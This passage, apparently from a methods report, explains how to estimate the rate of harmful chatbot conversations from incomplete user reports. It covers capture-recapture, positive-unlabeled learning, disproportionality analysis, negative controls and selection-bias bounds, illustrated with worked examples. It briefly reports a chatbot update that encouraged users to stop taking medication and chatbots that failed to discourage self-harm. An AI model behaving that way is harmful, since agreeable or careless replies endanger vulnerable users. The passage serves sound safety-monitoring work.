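Two incomplete records of the same harms can reveal how much both have missed. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals by catching some, marking them and seeing how many turned up in a second catch. In the invented month, suppose that classifiers also flagged 1,800 conversations that staff confirmed as harmful, and that users had reported 132 of those. The classifiers therefore caught 132 of the 440 reported harms, or 30%. If they caught the same share of all harms, the total is

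440 × 1,800 / 132 = 6,000

which is correct. Chance alone gives a 95% interval of about 5,200 to 6,800.

The same calculation can be done separately for conversations with the feature on and off. Suppose that, of the 132 cases both reported and flagged, 12 had the feature on. If 40 cases with the feature on were reported and 600 were flagged, the estimate is 40 × 600 / 12, or 2,000 harms. The other 120 shared cases, with 400 reported and 1,200 flagged, give an estimate of 4,000 harms with the feature off. If the feature was on in a fifth of conversations, the estimated harm rate is twice as high with it on. An outsider could work this out without reading any unrecorded conversations, though an estimate based on 12 shared cases is rough.

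*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a study of deaths in Gaza, lists the conditions that the two-list estimate requires. The population must not change between lists, and every case must have the same nonzero chance of appearing on a given list. The lists must also be independent of each other, and the analyst must match records between them without error.

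Independence is the hardest assumption to defend. Blatant harms are more likely both to upset a user and to trigger a classifier. If this raised the overlap from 132 to 220, the estimate would fall to 440 × 1,800 / 220 = 3,600, with an interval of about 3,300 to 3,900. That interval is narrower than before, but the true total is far outside it. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, give the parallel of cancer registries, which often combine death certificates with hospital records, two sources that both tend to include the more severe cases. The estimate can also be too high. If users mostly complained about harms that the classifiers weren't built to detect, and only 66 cases overlapped, it would be 12,000.

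Recorded covariates can remove some of the dependence. Suppose the classifiers caught 10% of harms with the feature on and 40% with it off. They would still flag 1,800 harms, but 164 of these would also be reported, and the pooled estimate would be about 4,800. Estimating the two groups separately gives 2,000 and 4,000 again. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) develops this weaker condition, which requires the lists to be independent only among cases with the same covariates.

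For the dependence that remains, Sun and colleagues propose setting limits on it instead of assuming it away. They measure it by the odds ratio between appearing on one list and appearing on the other, which is 1 if the lists are independent. For two lists,

missing cases = odds ratio × (cases only on list A × cases only on list B) / cases on both

In this example, 220 harms appear in both the reports and the flags, 220 only in the reports, and 1,580 only in the flags. An analyst who believes the odds ratio is between 1 and 3 estimates that 1,580 to 4,740 harms are missing from both, for a total of 3,600 to 6,760 before allowing for chance. This range includes the true total of 6,000, for which the odds ratio is about 2.5.

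A third independent source, such as a helpline, would let the analyst estimate the dependence between each pair of lists. (Staff escalations wouldn't do, because they start from the reports and flags.) Write n₁₁₀ for the number of harms on the first two lists but not the third, and so on. The usual estimate of the number missing from all three is

n₀₀₀ = (n₁₁₁ × n₁₀₀ × n₀₁₀ × n₀₀₁) / (n₁₁₀ × n₁₀₁ × n₀₁₁)

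This estimate assumes that the odds ratio between any two lists is the same for harms on the remaining list as for harms missing from it. Nobody can check that assumption without seeing the harms that are on no list. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) point out in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that two models can fit the lists identically and still give very different totals. They advise analysts who can't justify any such assumption not to publish an estimate.

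Harms that neither channel can detect don't affect the overlap. If another 1,000 conversations had harmed people in ways that no user noticed and no classifier recognized, the estimate would still be 6,000.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on AI agents by counting actions instead of harms. Each run replayed recorded sessions containing 316 to 353 actions. The sending and receiving software each logged the actions, and a separate record showed the final state of the files and databases the agents had used. Theodoro cut off both logs simultaneously for 15 to 45 seconds, so that an average of 7% of actions appeared in no record.

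Comparing the logs with the final state gave a 95% interval that contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Comparing the two logs with each other worked in only 10, and the estimate was 54 actions too low on average, because the same outage had erased the same actions from both. Theodoro had set aside another 23 runs, mostly after the laptop running them went to sleep or slowed down. Counting those as failures would lower the first comparison's success rate from 97% to 90%.

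Earlier simulations in the same paper show that the method can easily fail without warning. When the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state, the interval contained the true count only 19% of the time, though it was barely wider than before. Inexact matching also made the intervals less reliable. In one environment, they contained the true count 95% of the time when each action had an exact identifier, but 40% of the time when Theodoro matched records by what the action did. A researcher who had to match complaints to flags by date and topic could expect similar problems.

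### Learning from positive and unlabeled data

Machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem, in which they know that some cases are positive and know nothing about the rest. Here the positives are the 440 confirmed harms. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, call the share of positives that carry a label the label frequency, c. It is the same quantity as the chance that users report a harmful conversation, and it determines the harm rate:

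harm rate = labeled share of all traffic / c = 0.044% / c

Most of these methods assume that labels are "selected completely at random", meaning that every harmful conversation has the same chance of being reported. An analyst can then train a model to predict which conversations become confirmed reports and divide its output by that chance, c, to get the probability of harm.

The reports alone don't reveal c, so the analyst needs a further assumption. The analyst could assume that some recognizable kind of conversation is always harmful, and use the share of those conversations that users report as c. If the chatbot insulted the user with a slur in 300 conversations, and users reported 22 of them, c would be 7.3% and the harm rate 0.6%. But people probably report slurs more readily than bad medical advice. If they reported 60 of the 300 but still only 7.3% of harmful conversations overall,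 the analyst would take c to be 20% and put the harm rate at 0.22% instead of 0.6%. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, note that labeled positives, which here are the reported harmful conversations, may well be the more obvious ones. The analyst can instead let c vary with recorded features, but then has to know how it varies.

Shanmugam and Pierson found a way to compare two groups without knowing c for either. They assume that every label is correct and that, within a group, each harmful case has the same chance of a label. They also assume that cases with the same recorded features are equally likely to be harmful in both groups. The company would have to share only counts by topic, not transcripts. In the invented month, those counts might be:

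| Feature | Topic | Conversations | Confirmed harms | Confirmed harms per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Personal | 120,000 | 36 | 30 |
| On | Other | 80,000 | 4 | 5 |
| Off | Personal | 160,000 | 240 | 150 |
| Off | Other | 640,000 | 160 | 25 |

In both groups, confirmed harm is six times as common in personal conversations as in others, so we can assign personal conversations a risk of 6 units and others a risk of 1. With the feature on, 60% of conversations are personal, so the average risk is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4. With it off, 20% are personal and the average is 2. The relative risk is therefore 2, which is correct, although the raw counts make the feature look safer.

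The method works here because the feature's users have more personal conversations, while the feature has no effect on risk within a topic. If the feature doubled the risk in every topic, and both groups discussed the same topics, the method would give a relative risk of 1 and attribute the whole difference in confirmed harms to reporting. Shanmugam and Pierson suggest checking whether a more flexible model fits the labels better, but that check would not detect this error. They also show that when the group with more harm has the higher risk for given covariates, the estimate is too low and so still a useful lower bound. The method is better suited to questions about who is at risk than to questions about whether a product feature is dangerous.

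### Groups that appear too often among the reports

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, look for groups whose share of reports exceeds their share of the population, and work out when this must mean that the group suffers more harm. The analyst needs to know each group's share of the whole population, but not who was harmed.

They define the report-to-incidence ratio as the number of reports divided by the number of harms:

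ρ = P(R=1) / P(Y=1)

The ratio of reports to harms in the population is ρ = P(R=1) / P(Y=1), where R=1 means an interaction was reported and Y=1 means it caused harm. This ratio can exceed 1 because it counts unfounded reports as well as true ones. For a group G, the ratio is ρ_G = P(R=1 | G) / P(Y=1 | G). Suppose G's share of the reports is at least β times its share of the population, and ρ_G is at most b times ρ. Then G's relative risk, its harm rate divided by the population's, is at least β / b.

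The proof takes two steps. By Bayes' rule, the group's over-representation equals its relative reporting rate:

P(G | R=1) / P(G) = P(R=1 | G) / P(R=1) ≥ β

Since a reporting rate is a harm rate multiplied by a report-to-incidence ratio, dividing by the ratios gives

P(Y=1 | G) / P(Y=1) = [P(R=1 | G) / P(R=1)] × [ρ / ρ_G] ≥ β × (1 / b)

For example, if a group files 1.75 times its share of the reports, and no group's ratio is more than 1.25 times the average, the group's relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4.

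The test would miss the problem in the invented month because conversations with the feature on make up 20% of the traffic but only 18% of the reports, even though their relative risk is 1.67. The bound only protects against over-reporting, so it can't detect harm in groups that rarely complain.

Reports arrive one at a time, and an analyst who ran an ordinary significance test after each one would eventually raise a false alarm. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests that account for repeated checking and for the number of groups. In both applications, they set the chance of ever wrongly flagging a group at 10%. One version of the test treats each report as a bet that the group's share is above the threshold, and flags the group when the winnings are large enough.

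They tried this on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and tested for at least double representation, assuming that no group files mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. The betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on May 8. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk. But someone would first have had to suspect myocarditis, because the test only compares groups within a kind of complaint that has already been chosen.

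The mortgage test used real applications and simulated complaints. Dai and colleagues took about 183,000 applicants whom three large lenders had turned down, using US data for 2019, and divided them into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. In one scenario, 90% of applicants with healthy finances complained, compared with 10% of those in the worst financial position, and another scenario reversed these rates. For the betting test, the table gives averages over 100 random orderings.

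| β | Reports before first flag, mostly justified complaints | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports before first flag, mostly unjustified complaints | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 1.70 | 403 | 1.65 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1.77 | 718 | 1.68 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 1.82 | 1,688 | 1.71 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 1.98 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The groups the test flagged suffered more harm, even when most complaints were unjustified, but the mathematical guarantee is much weaker. With mostly unjustified complaints, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average, so a flag at β = 1.8 guaranteed a relative risk of at least 1.8 / 2.7, or only 0.67. A faster, approximate version of the test also did badly in one setting, where the flagged groups had an average relative risk of just 1.05.

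A system like this needs a steady supply of reports about one product. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose that companies, their business customers or outside bodies set up such a system. They knew of no public one for AI in mainstream use. They cite an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later, after complaints spread on social media. Problems that affect few people or don't make an entertaining post are unlikely to get the same attention.

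### Lessons from drug safety

Drug regulators have analyzed voluntary reports for decades, often without knowing how many people took each drug. They compare reports with other reports. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, describe the main measures, which start from four counts:

| | Event of interest | Other events |
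|---|---|---|
| Drug of interest | a | b |
| Other drugs | c | d |

The reporting odds ratio is (a / c) / (b / d), and the proportional reporting ratio is [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]. A common rule is to investigate further when the proportional reporting ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-square statistic is at least 4.

If the "drug" is the new feature and the "event" is confirmed harm, the reporting odds ratio is the odds ratio among reports. It is therefore 0.40 in the invented month, with the same reversal. Cutroneo and colleagues warn against reading a low ratio as evidence that a drug protects people, since under-reporting could also produce it.

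Publicity can create a false signal. Suppose 30 of 1,000 reports about one chatbot concern self-harm, as do 300 of 10,000 reports about its competitors, so the proportional ratio is 1. News stories about the first chatbot then prompt 60 people to report self-harm they would otherwise not have reported. The ratio rises to (90 / 1,060) / (300 / 10,000) = 2.8, although the chatbot is no more dangerous. Pharmacologists call this notoriety bias. It can spread to similar products, as when the withdrawal of the cholesterol drug cerivastatin drew attention to muscle damage from other statins. An analyst can look for it by checking whether the ratio jumped after the coverage.

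Many reports of a familiar problem can also hide a new one. If most reports about a chatbot concern its tone, the share that concern delusions will be small, even if delusions are more common among its users than among users of other chatbots. For these reasons, Cutroneo and colleagues treat disproportionality as a first screen for rare and unexpected effects, followed by a clinical review of the reports. They advise against using it to estimate incidence or rank drugs by risk, which would require data on how much each drug is used and how much its effects are under-reported.

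Disproportionality and the over-representation test differ mainly in what they compare the reports with. The over-representation test compares them with the population, so it requires usage data, but a general increase in complaints about something else doesn't affect it if the analyst excludes those complaints. Disproportionality compares reports with other reports, so it needs no usage data and may be all that an outside researcher can do.

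### Incident databases and usage totals

Public databases of AI incidents are further from the harm rate because they depend on press coverage, which favors attention-grabbing events, as Hoffmann notes in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, adds that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which covers failures of AI agents, says that none of its counts estimates incidence or prevalence, because a single research site supplies the largest block of records and cases where safeguards worked are seldom included.

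In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) try to work around the lack of data on unreported interactions by estimating trends. They estimate use and harm separately for two periods, reasoning that a bias that stays the same will cancel out when the periods are compared. They call a problem "escalating" if both use and harm per use rise, and "mitigating" if use rises while harm per use falls. They do not classify a trend when the evidence is too weak.

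The main case study examines how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users sought support. The databases were of little help. The OECD's AI incident monitor returned 77 matches for 2025, but most were duplicates or general articles, leaving only three distinct cases.

Mengesha and colleagues used company figures instead. They took OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and applied it to all major chatbots, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's tests, they estimated that 60% of replies were inadequate until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. The estimated number of conversations with inadequate replies rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but their share fell from 60% to 33%. Allowing for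 uncertainty, the framework gives a 59% weight to "mitigating", 32% to "unclassifiable" and 10% to "escalating".

The improvement in this estimate comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models, which the researchers also applied to its competitors. Those tests used difficult conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The calculation is a sensible way to combine public figures, but it is weak evidence about chatbots in general.

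The case study also shows why counts are hard to interpret even with an estimate of use. The AI Incident Database had two individual cases of self-harm or suicidal thoughts in 2024 and six in 2025. This threefold rise matches the rise in use, which suggests the risk per conversation stayed the same. If the risk fell by almost half, a case would have to be about 80% more likely to enter the database in 2025 to explain the counts. That is plausible after a year of lawsuits and news coverage, but with so few cases, the counts could also be due to chance.

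Reporting laws could eventually provide better data. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found AI-specific duties to report incidents only in the European Union and California, with New York to follow in 2027. The EU's rules cover high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models. California's require a handful of leading developers to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

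Mengesha and colleagues mention no requirement in any of these laws to submit usage totals with an incident report. They also found that, for most kinds of AI harm, usage figures either don't exist or aren't public. A regulator that received monthly conversation totals for each product and user group could at least test whether some groups file more than their share of complaints. To use capture-recapture, it would also need the company to record whether a user, a classifier or both flagged each confirmed harm.

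## Checking whether the estimate can be trusted

Some errors in a weighted harm rate show up in the weights, and an analyst can find them using only the traffic figures. Detecting errors that don't show up there, including the effect of harm on reporting, requires other evidence.

### Checks on the weights

The weights should add up to the number of interactions in the traffic, both overall and within every group the logs record. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's conversations are in languages other than English, but those languages make up only 12% of the weighted total. Then the model of who reports has probably left out language, and the estimate will undercount any harm that is more common in those conversations.

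A match is evidence that the weights are right only if the analyst didn't use the same fact to build them. For example, weights computed separately for conversations with a feature on and those with it off will reproduce the traffic in both groups, even if the weights are otherwise wrong. Stabilized weights should average about 1 instead of adding up to the traffic. In studies that follow users over time, Spreafico recommends repeating these checks for each period, because the set of people still under observation changes.

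Next, the analyst should check how much the estimate depends on a few cases, for example by recalculating it without the cases that have the largest weights. Lee, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization*, ran into this problem with hospital data for which they knew the right answer. A hospital in Seoul had tested for respiratory viruses in 7,726 episodes, and 12.72% were positive. For each of several blood tests, the researchers used only the episodes that also had a result for that test and weighted them by age, sex, department and time.

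Pediatric episodes made this difficult because nearly half (49.2%) were positive for a virus, but only 2.3% had a result for CK-MB, a marker of heart damage. Each episode with a result therefore had to represent about 43 pediatric episodes. The effective sample size for CK-MB was 1,363 out of 4,608.

The analyst should also look for groups that have traffic but no observed cases. If a chatbot's voice mode has no report button, its 50,000 conversations will produce no reports. A model that ignores voice mode will still give weights that add up to the full traffic, but it will use typed conversations to represent spoken ones. A small group can have no reports by chance. At the invented month's reporting rate of 0.24%, a group of 500 conversations would have none about 30% of the time, but a group of 50,000 should have about 120.

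Groups with very few observed results are also a warning sign. In the hospital data, 626 episodes had an estimated chance below 1% of having a result for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and only three of those episodes had a result.

### What trimming gives up

*A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches* notes that capping the largest weights, also called trimming, reduces variance but introduces bias. In the hospital study, Lee and colleagues capped the weights at the 1st and 99th percentiles. The table shows how large the bias can be by comparing the resulting estimates when the true rate was 12.72%.

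| Blood test | Effective sample size, as a share of cases | Unweighted | Weighted | Weighted and capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CK-MB | 29.6% | 8.01% | 11.06% | 8.61% |
| BNP | 36.5% | 9.28% | 10.87% | 8.54% |
| D-dimer | 34.7% | 8.54% | 8.93% | 8.28% |

Capping the weights undid most of the correction for CK-MB. For BNP and D-dimer (a marker of blood clotting), it gave a worse estimate than no weighting. The largest weights belong to cases from rarely tested groups, so shrinking them brings back the bias that weighting is supposed to remove. Even the uncapped estimates were too low, perhaps because the data didn't record why doctors ordered each test.

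In Spreafico's simulations, mild capping of the weights, at the 1st and 99th percentiles, often improved the estimates, except when most people had a real chance of either exposure. Spreafico recommends trying several limits. If the estimate changes a lot from one limit to the next, as it did for CK-MB, the result depends heavily on a handful of cases.

A fixed limit is especially risky with user reports, where low probabilities are normal. Suppose an analyst knew the correct reporting probabilities in the invented month but raised every one below 5% to 5%. Each harmless report would then count as 20 conversations instead of 500, and the normalized estimate would be 10.8% instead of 0.6%.

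### Good weights and a wrong answer

Passing all these checks does not rule out selection on the outcome, because none of them uses information about harm in the unreported conversations. In the invented month, weights based on the feature alone match the traffic in both groups, no weight is above 459, and capping changes almost nothing, but the estimate is still 17.9%.

Pan and Pan found the same problem in real data while studying chain-of-thought faithfulness, which is how far a model's written reasoning reflects the way it reaches its answers. GLM-5.3 scored 7.4 percentage points higher on the changed arithmetic problems whose original versions it had solved than on all the changed problems. Weighting by the number of editable steps removed only 23% to 34% of that gap.

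The weights showed no obvious problems. They averaged 1.95 across the 515 solved problems, so they added up to about 1,004, close to the 1,000 problems in the full set. The largest weight was 3.83, and GLM-5.3 had solved some problems of every length. The table shows what the weighting did not correct.

| Editable steps | Problems | Solved in original form | Changed version correct, all problems | Changed version correct, solved problems |
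|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 75% | 92.2% | 94.2% |
| 2 | 104 | 66% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| 3 | 232 | 56% | 37.9% | 40.8% |
| 5 | 223 | 51% | 42.6% | 49.6% |
| 7 | 100 | 42% | 32.0% | 40.5% |
| 8 | 123 | 36% | 41.5% | 50.0% |
| 11 | 103 | 30% | 55.3% | 61.3% |

Weighting with a separate probability for each length corrects the mix of short and long problems. But it still uses the solved problems in each row to represent the unsolved ones, and in six of the seven rows the solved problems had a higher score. Averaged over all 1,000 problems, the last two columns differ by 4.8 percentage points, which is the error that remained after weighting.

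Length was also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since GLM-5.3 did better on changed problems with eleven steps than on those with eight. Pan and Pan suggest that the deepest problems may have been easier because their steps formed a sequence instead of branching, but they could not determine what caused the rest of the gap. They knew it existed only because they had also scored the changed versions of the unsolved problems. They advise scoring every problem when possible, just as a developer with access to all traffic should draw an audit sample.

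Weighting with a misspecified model can increase bias. In the simulations in *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization*, it did so when the exposure had little effect on selection, but it reduced bias when the effect was large.

### Negative controls

A negative control is an outcome that the exposure cannot affect, so any association between the two among the observed cases must come from selection or some other bias. Gkatzionis and colleagues used the baby's sex as a negative control in their Bristol study.

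In *Using Negative Control Outcomes to Detect Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization Studies*, Gkatzionis, Davey Smith and Tilling (2026) used participants' sex as a control in UK Biobank, a large health study whose participants don't represent the population. They estimated the effects of various traits from the genetic variants linked to them. Alcohol consumption, education, body mass index and reaction time all appeared to affect a person's sex, which is impossible.

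After weighting to match a representative survey, none of the four associations was statistically significant, although the one for education was no smaller and had only become less precise. The control was also informative about other results, because the four estimated effects on other outcomes that weighting clearly changed were all effects of education. For example, the estimated effect of education on smoking went from −0.087 to −0.151.

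Some negative controls detect selection bias more reliably than others. Gkatzionis and colleagues compared seven kinds under 16 patterns of selection. Three kinds signaled bias exactly when it existed, and all three were related to the confounders of the exposure and the outcome. A control that itself affected participation could give a false alarm. The researchers also stress that a negative control can detect selection bias but does not measure its size.

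Server outages could be a control for a chatbot. Suppose outages interrupt 1% of conversations whether the new feature is on or off, and users report 1% of these outages with the feature on and 5% with it off. The file then contains 20 outage reports with the feature on and 400 with it off, which is a fifth as many per conversation with the feature on. The feature can't prevent outages, so either it discourages reporting or the people who use it are less inclined to report.

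Equal reporting of outages would be weaker evidence that harm reports are unbiased. Agreeable replies may stop a user from noticing bad advice, but users will notice an outage regardless. A better control, though hard to find, would be a problem that users notice and judge in much the same way as harm but that the feature cannot influence.

The number of reports can also change while the harm rate stays constant. Suppose the company moves the report button from a menu to the space below each reply, and every reporting probability doubles. Confirmed harms rise from 440 to 880, and an analyst who still uses the old probabilities will estimate a harm rate of 1.2% instead of 0.6%. The company can measure the change in reporting by showing the new button to a random half of users first. The button's position shouldn't affect whether a reply harms anyone, so any difference in confirmed harms per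 conversation comes from reporting.

Publicity can affect reporting in one group more than in another. Suppose a news story teaches people who use the feature to recognize harm, and they begin to report 10% of harmful conversations instead of 2%. Confirmed harms in conversations with the feature on rise from 40 to 200, and the odds ratio among reports rises from 0.40 to 2.01. The feature seems to have gone from protective to harmful in a month, though only the reporting has changed. The new odds ratio happens to be correct, because both groups now report at the same rate. Conversations that ended before the story appeared are a useful control, because the story can't have changed how many of them were harmful. A surge of late reports about them therefore shows that people have become more willing to report.

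Researchers can use controls to improve an analysis as well as to test it. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (Demirel, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) cites a COVID-19 vaccine study that used negative controls to repeatedly revise its list of adjustment variables. The paper also describes how it took a randomized trial to settle whether hormone therapy protected women against heart disease and stroke. Early observational results from the Women's Health Initiative suggested that it did, but the trial found an increased risk. Among women who had started therapy before enrolling, those who had avoided early complications were more likely to be in the observational study's treated group.

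### Letting harm affect reporting

If no audit or experiment is possible, the analyst can calculate how the estimate would change under different assumptions about reporting. This is called sensitivity analysis. The simplest version has one parameter, γ, which is the odds that a user reports a harmful conversation divided by the odds for a harmless one with the same feature setting:

logit P(R=1 | X, Y) = α(X) + log(γ) × Y

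When γ is 1, selection is ignorable given the feature. The reports don't reveal γ, but choosing a value determines the harm rate. If a group has h harmful and m harmless reports, the odds of harm among its reports are h/m, and the odds among its unreported conversations are h/m divided by γ. Therefore

share of unreported conversations that are harmful = h / (h + γm)

Multiplying this share by the number of unreported conversations and adding the h reported harms gives the total for the group. In the invented month, the harm rates would be:

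| γ | Feature on | Feature off | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 20.1% | 17.9% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| 40 | 0.27% | 0.67% | 0.59% |
| 100 | 0.12% | 0.30% | 0.26% |

The analyst should plot the estimate against γ, preferably on logarithmic scales because both vary widely. Once γ is above about 10, doubling it roughly halves the estimate. Shading the plausible values of γ on the plot then shows the plausible harm rates. If surveys suggested that γ was between 20 and 100, the harm rate would be between 0.26% and 1.1%.

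The feature looks safer in every row because each row uses the same γ for both groups. A single γ can give the correct overall rate, as γ = 40 nearly does, and still make the wrong group look safer.

Correcting the comparison requires a second parameter, the selection factor from the collider formula, which compares harm's effect on reporting when the feature is on with its effect when the feature is off. The true odds ratio is the observed 0.40 divided by this factor, so it is above 1 whenever the factor is below 0.40.

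The analyst can put this in terms a product team could judge. Suppose that with the feature off, harmful interactions are 50 times as likely to be reported as harmless ones. The feature then raises the odds of harm if harmful interactions are less than 20 times as likely to be reported with it on. In the invented month, they are 10 times as likely to be reported with the feature on.

Griffith and colleagues built a web tool for a similar search. Users enter an observed association and explore which patterns of selection could have produced it without any causal effect. They applied it to a report that smoking protected against COVID-19 and found that selection could create large associations of this kind.

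### Bounds on selection bias

A bound gives the largest bias that selection of a given strength could cause. *Bounding bias due to selection* assumes that, within each exposure group, harm and selection are related only through some unmeasured factor U, such as distress. Four numbers describe U:

- a₁ and a₀ are the largest factors by which U can change the risk of harm, with and without the exposure.
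- b₁ is the largest factor by which any level of U is more common among observed cases than unobserved ones, with the exposure.
- b₀ is the largest factor by which any level of U is more common among unobserved cases than observed ones, without the exposure.

Smith and VanderWeele proved that

observed risk ratio / true risk ratio ≤ [a₁b₁ / (a₁ + b₁ − 1)] × [a₀b₀ / (a₀ + b₀ − 1)]

They apply this to a Brazilian study that found an odds ratio of 73.1 between Zika infection in pregnancy and microcephaly, an unusually small head in a baby. For a rare outcome, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio. The study missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion, and access to medical care could have affected both those endings and microcephaly. If a₁ and a₀ are 2, b₁ is 1.7 and b₀ is 1.5, the bound is 1.51. Dividing 73.1 by 1.51 gives a lower limit of 48.4 for the odds ratio.

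An analyst who can't guess the four numbers can assume they are equal and ask how large they would have to be to explain the whole association. For an observed risk ratio RR, each must be at least

√RR + √(RR − √RR)

This value is 16.6 in the Zika study, which is implausibly large. In the invented month, the observed risk ratio is 0.46. The formula requires a ratio above 1, so the analyst swaps the two groups, which turns 0.46 into 2.19. The formula then gives 2.3, so a fairly ordinary unmeasured factor could account for all of the apparent protection. An unmeasured factor would need a value of 3.6 to hide a true doubling of risk.

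With user reports, however, distress can't be the only link between harm and selection, because people complain about the harm itself. A simpler version of the bound handles this by letting U be selection. If harm is more common among observed cases than unobserved ones in both the exposed and unexposed groups, the bound is the ratio of the harm rate in observed cases to the rate in unobserved cases within the exposed group. Smith and VanderWeele apply this version to a dispute about estrogen and endometrial cancer. The odds ratio was 11.98 in a conventional sample but 2.30 among women who had undergone a diagnostic procedure. Selection could explain the difference only if, among women not taking estrogen, cancer was at least 5.2 times as common in those who had undergone the procedure as in those who had not.

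In the invented month, the conversations with the feature off become the exposed group after the swap. Selection could explain the apparent protection if harm were at least 2.19 times as common in reported conversations as in unreported ones, and it is about 45 times as common (20.1% compared with 0.45%). With a bound of 45, the feature's true effect could be anything up to a twentyfold increase in risk, so the reports provide no real evidence that it protects anyone.

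The bound is a worst case, and the actual bias may be much smaller. It also doesn't cover confounding or labeling errors, which the analyst has to deal with separately. SelectionBias, an R package on CRAN, calculates this bound and several later ones, including one that needs no assumptions about U.

### What a published harm rate should state

Readers can judge a harm rate only if the publisher explains how it was produced. For the simple random audit of the invented month, the statement would cover:

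- the population: conversations held that month, with a count of any that the company had deleted or promised not to read
- the unit: one conversation, not one message or one user
- the definition of harm, including how severe it must be and whether signs of risk count
- the channel: all 2,428 user reports, plus a random 20,000 of the unreported conversations
- the selection assumptions: none beyond the known sampling probabilities, whereas a rate based on reports alone would need a stated range for γ
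- label error: who or what labeled the conversations, the measured sensitivity and specificity, and whether the rate includes a correction
- the interval: 0.50% to 0.70%, with a note that it covers only sampling error
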